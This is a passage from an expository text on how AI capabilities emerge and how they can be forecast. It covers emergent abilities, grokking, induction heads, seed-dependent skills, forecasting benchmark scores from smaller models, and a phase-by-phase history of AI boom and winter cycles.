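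where *S* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that turn tokens into numbers. The law fitted very well for *k* from 1 to 100. It broke down at 20,000 and above, where the top guesses include much of the vocabulary and even a poor model nearly always succeeds.

If a task requires *N* right tokens in a row, and successes are independent, the chance of getting them all is RBP<sub>*k*</sub> multiplied by itself *N* times. That gives

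chance of success ≈ exp(−*C* · *N* · *S*<sup>−α</sup>)

where *C* is a constant. The curve stays near zero for small models, then rises and levels off near one, as in many reports of emergence. The argument therefore extends to greedy sampling. It extends less well to top-*k* sampling, in which the program draws at random from the *k* likeliest tokens, because the right token can be among them and still not come up.

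The formula also shows a limit of the whole argument, because all-or-nothing scoring hides the early part of a fast improvement but can't turn very slow progress into a rapid rise. On the usual chart, with a logarithmic axis for model size, a larger *N* moves the curve to the right without making it steeper, although Yue and colleagues say that longer answers sharpen the rise. The steepness depends on α, which they found to be below 0.1 for *k* = 1. With α that low, a model would have to be more than two million times larger to go from 5% to 50% success. Where language models went from failure to success within a tenfold increase in size, the individual steps must have improved much faster than the average token does.

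### What rescoring leaves open

Graded scores often don't measure what matters to the person using the model. A computer program with 29 correct lines out of 30 may not run, and a payment to an account number with one wrong digit won't reach the intended account. The steep column of the 30-step table is more relevant to these users. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want.

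Some jumps also survive graded scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on trillions of tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them at regular points along the way. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores rose from the start as pretraining loss fell. The other four were the exam benchmark MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in both languages. On these, all three models stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved. (The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens.)

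Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the right answer, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but that improvement required no knowledge of the subject. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. One that picks an option at random and gives it 70%, with 10% for each of the others, averages 1.02. A model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses, while its accuracy stays at 25%. This weakens the LaMDA result, since a smoothly improving Brier score doesn't by itself show smoothly growing ability.

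Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise only after the loss had fallen below the threshold, and then climbed gradually. But a forecaster who had only the flat part of the curve still couldn't have predicted the rise. Du and colleagues also didn't apply graded scoring to the maths problems, where a correct answer takes several steps and the 30-step argument is strongest.

The most important objection for forecasting is that Schaeffer and colleagues chose their graded scores after the large models existed and everyone knew which tasks had jumped. To forecast a jump, someone would have to choose the score in advance, fit a curve to small models' results and convert the predicted score into accuracy on whole answers. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that the loss on the right answer improved in small models while their accuracy stayed flat. They pointed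 out that they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply. Researchers have since used the same idea to build methods for predicting benchmark scores.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of abilities appearing suddenly but not others. It bases this partly on sharp changes that researchers have found within single training runs. Researchers can locate a change more precisely within a training run than by comparing models of different sizes, because they can save a copy of the model every few hundred or thousand steps.

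### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their main example used division on a clock with 97 numbers. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, so the network got no hint that 8 comes after 7. They trained the network on half of all possible equations and tested it on the other half.

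The network got nearly all the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the test equations, it was hardly better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking. For most of the run, the network had only memorized its examples, and an observer would have had good reason to stop the training.

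Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what was happening inside similar networks that learned addition. The networks had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding two numbers meant combining two turns. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at each step. They split training into three phases:

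1. The network memorizes the training equations.
2. The rotation method gradually grows stronger alongside the memorized answers, while test accuracy remains poor.
3. The memorized answers fade, and test accuracy shoots up.

Accuracy therefore jumped suddenly even though the mechanism behind it had developed gradually. Someone with the right measurement could have foreseen the jump, but Nanda and colleagues could only define that measurement after analyzing a network that had already learned the task. Nobody can yet define such a measurement for an ability that no model has.

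Grokking also depends heavily on the set-up. For their million-step example, Power and colleagues left out weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small, to show how late the improvement can come. With more training data, the gap between training and test accuracy mostly closed. On a related task, when they trained on about 25–30% of the equations, each further 1% cut in the data lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%, so the delay followed a pattern. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic like that of Power and colleagues. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between the parameter sizes that suit the training examples and those that suit new ones.

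Du and colleagues note that large language models have typically not fitted their training text fully, whereas a grokking network has memorized its examples long before it improves on new ones. A large model could still memorize one narrow topic and grok it later, but the arithmetic experiments don't show how often this happens.

### Induction heads

A change closer to ordinary language modelling happens early in training. Suppose a story mentions "Professor Okafor" and the word "Professor" appears again a page later. "Okafor" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never occurred in the training text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied the mechanism behind this guess in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

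The mechanism uses two attention heads, which are parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first head marks each token with the token that came before it, so "Okafor" carries the mark "Professor". When "Professor" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds the token with that mark and raises the probability of "Okafor". The induction head uses the first head's output, so it must be in a later layer, and a transformer with only one layer can't form this mechanism.

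Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much the model benefits from earlier text. In every model with more than one layer, most of this gain arrived in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. The gain was large enough to make a bump in the overall training loss. Induction heads are therefore a partial exception to the quantization model of the previous section, in which each new skill changes the average loss too little to notice.

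When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form earlier or later, the improvement in learning from the preceding text also came earlier or later. When they disabled the heads in small models, the models lost much of this ability. For large models, they had mainly correlations, and they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most of the ability as only medium.

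Later studies used simpler models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss fell abruptly to almost zero as the heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues derived how long the heads take to form in a minimal version of the task. The time grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the wait. The timing of a sudden change can therefore be predictable, at least in a model simple enough to analyse.

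Induction heads also appeared in both small and large models, so a developer who had tracked a few small models would expect the same change in the next large one. The developer would have no earlier examples to go by for an ability that no existing model has.

### Learning to spell

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change in a model trained on ordinary text. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the run with five random seeds. At intervals during training, they had the model generate text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

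Training and test loss changed smoothly, but several word statistics shifted together around epochs 230–250 of 600 (an epoch is the study's unit of training time). The average length of correct words began to jump from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, and correct words became more evenly spaced through the text. Hong and Hong argue that the shift can't be an effect of scoring because so many measures changed at once.

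That argument isn't convincing. A three-letter word counts only if all three letters are right, which is all-or-nothing scoring on a small scale. The model also generated text mostly by greedy sampling, so a tiny change in probability could replace one letter with another throughout the text. And every statistic came from the same generated text and depended on the same definition of a word, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment does show that a loss curve may reveal little, since the model went from fragments such as "th" and "yo" to recognizable words without any visible change in the loss.

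### Identical runs with different abilities

A training run starts with random parameter values and usually presents the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so researchers can repeat a run and change only the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two groups, with some runs doing well and others failing almost completely. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

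Training only one model of each size can make a gradual trend look like a sudden jump. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10% for a small model, 40% for a medium one, 70% for a large one and 95% for a very large one. A developer who trains one of each may well get two failures followed by two successes, and may conclude that the skill requires a large model, even though the medium model would have learned it with some other random seeds.

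Zhao and colleagues did find real minimum sizes. No model with a single layer learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they made it. But the minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

They found the same split in a grammar task. To turn "The dog that can swim has eaten" into a question, English speakers move "has" to the front. A cruder rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Can the dog that swim has eaten?" The example questions in the training data fitted both rules. Among six-layer models trained on the same mixture of sentences, most followed the English rule every time on new sentences, and some never did.

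When Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the tasks instead of accuracy, the runs still fell into separate groups, so scoring rules don't explain these results. The same runs' loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster. Two models can therefore have almost the same pretraining loss but differ completely on a particular skill.

Their evidence from larger models is less direct. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they replaced part of the final layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with random values and continued training. With 10% of MMLU questions in the data, runs of the half-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. Since guessing earns 25%, much of the split came from whether the model had learned to answer with a letter.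 The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format every time.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with each size trained from scratch using ten seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, which requires something like an induction head. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned it, while some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

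The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the copy that had just gained the ability and imposed them on the copy before it. Doing this for a handful of attention heads recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the lack of these patterns had limited the earlier copy's performance.

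They then trained transformers on artificial grids in which each cell depends on a few neighbours. As they made the grid longer, the loss stopped falling smoothly and instead stayed flat for long periods before dropping suddenly. At 512 cells, the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When they steered the model's attention towards the right cells, it learned almost at once. The rule was the same throughout, and the longer grid only made the relevant cells harder to find.

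### From small models to frontier models

With small models, researchers can repeat a training run, change one thing and look inside the model. Such experiments have shown that some sudden changes are real and that missing attention patterns can cause them. They have also shown that some apparent jumps come from the scoring method or from training only one model per size. These results are evidence against the claims that learned abilities always grow smoothly and that every reported jump is a measurement error.

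It is much harder to say how often frontier models change suddenly, or by how much. The largest model in Baherwani and colleagues' seed experiments took less than 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train, while the largest runs up to 2025 probably took more than 10<sup>26</sup>, over 100,000 times as many. The tasks were also simple, such as continuing a pattern. Finding a flaw in a large piece of software takes many skills, and we can't learn from an experiment on a single skill whether lacking one would block the whole job or only make the result worse.

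None of these experiments tests the large-scale reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, either. In that training, the developer chooses the tasks and the model can check and correct its own steps, so the 30-step calculation and the waiting time for an induction head do not apply directly.

The seed experiments raise a practical problem for frontier developers, who can seldom afford to train their largest model more than once. If it lacks some ability, they can't easily tell whether the model was too small or the run was unlucky. They also can't rule out that a competitor using much the same recipe will get the ability.

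## Prediction tests: forecasting a large model from smaller ones

A developer that can afford only one large training run can still afford many small ones, and can use them to forecast the large model's test scores. This is easiest for a known benchmark when the developer builds all the models with the same recipe at different sizes. It is harder when the data, design or training method changes. If nobody has thought to test an ability, the developer has no small-model scores to forecast from.

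### From compute to loss to score

The standard method has two steps:

1. Train a series of small models, fit a scaling law, and read off the loss that the large model should reach with its planned compute.
2. Test the small models on a benchmark, fit a curve that relates loss to score, and read off the score at the loss from step one.

For the second step, researchers often use a logistic curve, which starts near the score from guessing, rises and then levels off:

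score = *b* + *a* / (1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*L* − *L*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

Here *L* is the loss, *b* is the score from guessing, and *a* is the most a model can gain above *b*. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss at which a model has made half that gain, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises. In an invented example, a four-option test has *b* = 25%, *a* = 75%, *L*<sub>0</sub> = 2.0 and *k* = 10.

| Loss | Score |
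| --- | --- |
| 2.6 | 25.2% |
| 2.5 | 25.5% |
| 2.4 | 26.3% |
| 2.2 | 33.9% |
| 2.1 | 45.2% |
| 2.0 | 62.5% |
| 1.9 | 79.8% |

If step one predicts a loss of 2.0 and the model only reaches 2.1, the forecast score is 17 points too high. The same error between 2.5 and 2.6 would hardly change the forecast. Step two is unreliable if the small models all have losses of 2.4 or more. Chance typically moves a score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.4 points, so the forecaster can't distinguish these models' scores from guessing or tell at what loss scores will start to rise.

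Step one can also go wrong, even though loss falls smoothly. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting procedure can each affect the result. Most of the papers left out details needed to reproduce their results.

In their 2026 experiments on very small models, Lourie and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to independent samples of training runs. The laws worked well for models about ten times larger, but they gave very different values for the floor, and a long extrapolation depends mostly on the floor. The treatment of the floor can therefore change which design looks better. When they compared two transformer designs, the one that scaled worse over the tested sizes appeared to eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but not if both shared one.

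### GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and it was accurate.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Here it skipped the loss and related the score directly to compute:

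average of −log(pass rate) = α · *C*<sup>−*k*</sup>

The pass rate is a graded score: the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. OpenAI registered its prediction before GPT-4 had finished training, whereas the rescoring of emergent abilities came after the models had been trained.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It said the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The formula needs a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI could not have used it to predict success on a problem that every smaller model always failed.

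One task in the report, Hindsight Neglect, went against the trend. It asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of winning $50 and a 10% chance of losing $10, and loses. He was right to take it, because the bet gains him $44 on average. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the prompt begins with solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model can learn from those examples to judge a bet by its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones. Anyone extrapolating from them would have predicted a lower score for GPT-4, but it got almost every question right.

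### The probability of the wrong options

OpenAI's programming problems had no list of options. Many benchmarks do, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which multiple-choice scores stop being predictable. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed the calculation for each question:

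1. The model gives the right option a probability, out of everything it could write next.
2. The scoring program divides that by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. The model gets the mark if the right option has the largest share.

At each stage, they measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Only about 40% did at the second stage, and the correlations were weaker still at the third.

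Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from pretraining loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right one of four options a probability of 40% is marked correct if it gives each of the others 20%, but not if it gives one of them 60%. Pretraining loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so it doesn't determine how the model divides the remaining probability.

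In these tests, the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as compute grew, perhaps because larger models are better at recognizing plausible answers. But among cases with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Switching to the Brier score didn't restore predictability, since that score also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

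Schaeffer and colleagues' results may make forecasting look harder than it is. Each question is scored zero or one, while forecasters usually want the average over hundreds or thousands of questions. They argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out in the average, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to beating the right answer. That seems correct, but they measured correlations for individual questions rather than the error of forecasts for whole benchmarks.

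### How many tasks follow a simple curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often step two works. Using another group's published results on 46 tasks, they tested whether each task's score followed a simple curve as loss fell. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its early part.

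Results on the same task could also differ between experimental setups. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one group's experiments and followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, measuring loss on code instead of web text reversed which of two training collections looked better.

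I would expect the 39% to depend heavily on the range of models tested.

One group found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, using models that covered a narrow range of losses, but the other group found one using models that covered a wider range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular with larger models. This doesn't help forecasters much, because they have to decide which tasks to trust before seeing those models' results.

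### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Two methods from 2026 replace the single loss figure with more detailed information. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict a model's scores over the last 80% of a training run. Its inputs are the model's scores from the first 20% and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 tokens of test text. Its training data came from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, scored on 66 tasks.

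On new runs, the network's forecasts missed by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss, so all of their error came from step two. But unlike the network, the curves did not use early scores from the run being forecast. A version of the network that saw only past scores, without token probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement.

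An error of two points is also less impressive on tasks where scores vary little. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.9 for always predicting the average score from the training data. On BoolQ, the errors were 5.3 and 7.0. The network's uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, since its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead measure how well a model predicts worked solutions by human experts or stronger models. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the earlier ones. They combine ten measures, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 proxy metrics.

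They tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, a model with seven billion parameters and public training records. They used results up to step 80,000 to predict its scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute.

The results for individual benchmarks were less consistent. Proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten. On ARC Easy they missed by 4.9 points, while the loss-based forecast missed by 0.1. On OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points, while the compute-based forecast was almost exactly right. The test used one model and one final score per benchmark, so some of the near-perfect forecasts were probably luck.

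Both methods work only after the training run has started. They can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but these tests don't show that the developer could forecast a larger model before training it. Patel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their curves hold across model sizes.

### When the recipe changes

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) directly compare forecasting within a model family and across families in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*. They fitted a formula to versions of two models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The formula relates scores to training compute and to the length of the prompt, which they filled with worked examples. They then used it to forecast the scores of five other models. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below the forecast.

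| Model | Compute, relative to the 13-billion Llama 2 | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 5.4 times | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 13 times | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.6 times | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.16 times | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.25 times | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |

The forecasts for the larger Llama 2 model were all within about three points. The largest error was for Google's Gemma-2-2B, which scored 26 points higher than predicted on common sense. The two smaller Gemma 2 models beat all their forecasts, possibly because Google trained them to imitate a larger model's predictions, which the formula doesn't account for. Hu and colleagues found a similar weakness in logistic curves, whose error was about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar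 ones.

An earlier method deals with this by using benchmark scores in place of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 public models from 21 families. Three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the variation across a set of standard benchmarks, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. They then used two relationships:

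log-odds of success on a harder task ≈ α + β · *S*

*S* ≈ ν<sub>*f*</sub> + θ<sub>*f*</sub> · log *C*

*S* stands for a model's combined scores and *f* for its family. The first relationship is the same for every family, so researchers can fit it to all the public models at once. The second differs between families because some training recipes produce more ability from the same compute.

Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. But they needed GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, so GPT-4 had to exist first. The method is useful when the harder test is expensive to run. To forecast a model before training it, a developer also needs the second relationship, whose values are unknown for a new training recipe.

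Sometimes a forecast only needs to predict which model will do better. Patel and colleagues used their proxy metrics to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on held-out benchmarks. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on web text. Loss works well within a family but was a poor guide to the order of models with different recipes.

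*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to forecast the best scores developers can get from a given amount of pretraining compute. The researchers collected scores for about 7,000 models, including many that developers had trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute, then compared it with the scores of models from the following months. On four of the benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

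This test is easier than it sounds, because a line drawn at a perfect score would have every model below it and miss the target by only two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second measure that penalizes lines drawn too high. On that measure, the S-shaped lines had 21% less error on later models than flat lines that ignored compute. They compared the periods only at levels of compute found in both, so the test shows how long the relationship lasts, not whether it extends to larger models.

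The relationship didn't last in mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on the hardest problems in MATH, a competition-style benchmark, rose from 3% to 94% between the start of the data in 2022 and its end in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Newer models of a given size often train on more text, so extra compute probably explains part of the rise. But the attainable maths score also rose at fixed compute, and a forecaster who assumed that training methods would stay the same would have been far too pessimistic.

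### Abilities that no small model has shown

Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on one task, can enable models to do a task they otherwise fail. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues used this to forecast abilities that small models lacked. When they fine-tuned on more examples of a task, smaller models began to score above chance. They measured how the model size needed to beat chance changed with the number of examples, and used the trend to estimate the size needed without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

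This helps with the flat part of the logistic curve, but a forecaster must still name the ability and collect examples of it. Similarly, the proxy metrics need expert solutions, and Ruan and colleagues' method needs other models' scores on the task. Hu and colleagues' network did well on 13 tasks left out of its training, but it still used the model's early scores on those tasks.

Loss can help somewhat, though indirectly, in forecasting abilities that nobody has named. In their work on small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar abilities, whatever their size or design. If a developer finds a way to reach an old model's loss with less compute, the new model should have roughly the old model's abilities, including any that nobody has tested. But this evidence comes from benchmark scores, and the seed experiments in the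 previous section found exceptions for particular skills. The relationship also doesn't hold when the developer changes the training data. When a frontier model reaches a lower loss than any earlier model, forecasters have no model of equal loss to compare it with.

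## The history of AI, phase by phase

Forecasts from small models work best while developers keep using the same method. AI researchers have changed their whole method several times since 1956. For roughly the first three decades, their leading programs were hand-designed, so we can compare those programs with learned systems.

| Phase | Leading method | Hand-designed or learned? | Money and attention |
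| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 to the mid-1960s | Logic and search programs | Hand-designed | Rising |
| Mid-1960s to about 1980 | Programs with hand-coded knowledge | Hand-designed | Cuts at some leading laboratories |
| 1980s | Expert systems | Hand-designed | Boom, then collapse |
| Late 1980s to 2011 | Statistical models, with neural networks on the margins | Mostly learned | Low, then recovering |
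| 2012 to about 2017 | Deep neural networks | Learned | Boom |
| About 2018 to 2024 | Large-scale pretraining | Learned | Boom |
| Since late 2024 | Reasoning models | Learned | Boom |

The dates are rough, and the phases overlap.

### Early programs and the first cuts

The field took shape at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Most of its founders wrote symbolic programs, which manipulate statements using hand-coded rules of logic. Frank Rosenblatt instead built a machine that learned, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights (now called parameters) and eight outputs, and it learned to recognize images by adjusting the weights as it saw examples.

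Cold War money paid for both approaches. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that by some accounts ARPA, the US military's research agency, spent more on AI than all other funders worldwide combined, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford.

The first big disappointment was machine translation, mainly of Russian science. One program translated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". ALPAC (1966), an advisory committee's report for three US agencies, described a test of scientific translations. People reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

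ALPAC also pointed out that sentences from a 1954 demonstration read better than the new output, as if machine translation had become worse. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, while the newer programs had to translate unprepared articles. The newer programs translated badly, but their task was much harder.

The ALPAC report ended most US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Hutchins adds that some projects had already stopped, including the Georgetown University project that ALPAC singled out, which had received no funding since 1963. He also thinks the government had spent closer to $12–13 million on this research than the $20 million ALPAC reported.

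Learned systems had their own setback in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. They showed that a network with a single layer of weights can't make some simple distinctions, such as whether the number of lit pixels is odd or even. Lighting a pixel changes the answer from even to odd in some images and from odd to even in others, but the pixel's weight always pushes the network's total in the same direction. Researchers knew that extra layers would remove this limit, but they had no good way to train networks with more than one layer.

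In Britain, the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI in 1973. The Science Research Council had commissioned it, according to Haigh, specifically to justify withdrawing money from a laboratory in Edinburgh. Meanwhile, Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose.

These cuts are usually called the first AI winter, but Haigh argues that they affected only a few elite laboratories. Membership of SIGART, a society for people interested in AI, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. This growth is good evidence against a general loss of interest, though it doesn't show what the programs could do.

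### Expert systems

By the 1970s, many researchers had concluded that their programs lacked knowledge more than they lacked reasoning power. An expert system applies rules from human specialists to a narrow problem, such as diagnosing blood infections. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh, describes how engineers built one:

1. They interviewed experts and wrote candidate rules.
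2. They ran the rules on test cases.
3. When the system made a mistake, they followed the chain of rules that had led to it.
4. They asked the expert what to change, and tried again.

This is also a kind of trial and error, but people choose each change and can read the result.

The best advertisement for expert systems was XCON, which turned customers' computer orders into manufacturing plans for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first release had 480 rules. By DEC's own account, XCON and a sister system together cut costs by over $40 million a year. Fear of Japan's national computing programme also brought in government money. In 1983, DARPA (formerly ARPA) started its Strategic Computing Initiative, with self-driving military vehicles as a test case.

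At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which that initiative failed, the startups closed and everybody renamed their projects to avoid mentioning AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter". Much of it happened, as DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and the market for expert systems collapsed.

The main technical problem was maintenance. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* cites another cause, the systems' need for special hardware that couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. Neither explanation means that the systems' performance declined. Companies went on automating decisions with hand-written rules, often under the name "business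 logic".

Cyc, the most ambitious project of the period, is a better example of a stall in ability. Douglas Lenat estimated in the 1980s that his team could write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge in about 2,000 person-years, and that the program could then learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has about 30 million rules and still hasn't become the general reasoner he wanted, partly because his team couldn't make so much knowledge consistent.

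This second winter was much broader than the first. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and didn't bottom out until about 1999. By 2010, references to AI in a large collection of English text were less than a third as common as at their peak. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* observes that a commercial bust of this kind also reduces research funding.

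### The quieter years

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation. This method works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Gradient descent can then adjust all the layers at once, which perceptron researchers had no way to do.

The method needed a lot of data and computing power, so its first successes were small. Bell Labs began training networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service. Its technology went into commercial check-reading machines in 1996.

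Statistical models of language got further. In the 1970s, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek stopped trying to write down the rules of English and estimated from text which words tend to follow which. Its largest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but each sentence took a mainframe all night. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be usable, with a similar approach.

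Learned methods took over speech and language during the AI winter. But by 2012, several researchers thought these methods were nearing their limits. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in May 2012 that software for vision and language tended to plateau well below human ability, and that further gains were extremely slow. Another researcher thought transcription of conversations was levelling off at error rates of 20–50%.

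Parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure, fits this description. Reported accuracy rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but only to 93% by 2008. Progress had clearly become harder, although the tests aren't strictly comparable and the percentages exaggerate the slowdown, since going from 90% to 93% removes nearly a third of the remaining errors.

### From AlexNet to reasoning models

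Five months after Davis wrote, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Their network, AlexNet, had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 25% for the other entrants. Companies and investors soon moved into neural networks, and the resulting boom eventually exceeded the one in expert systems.

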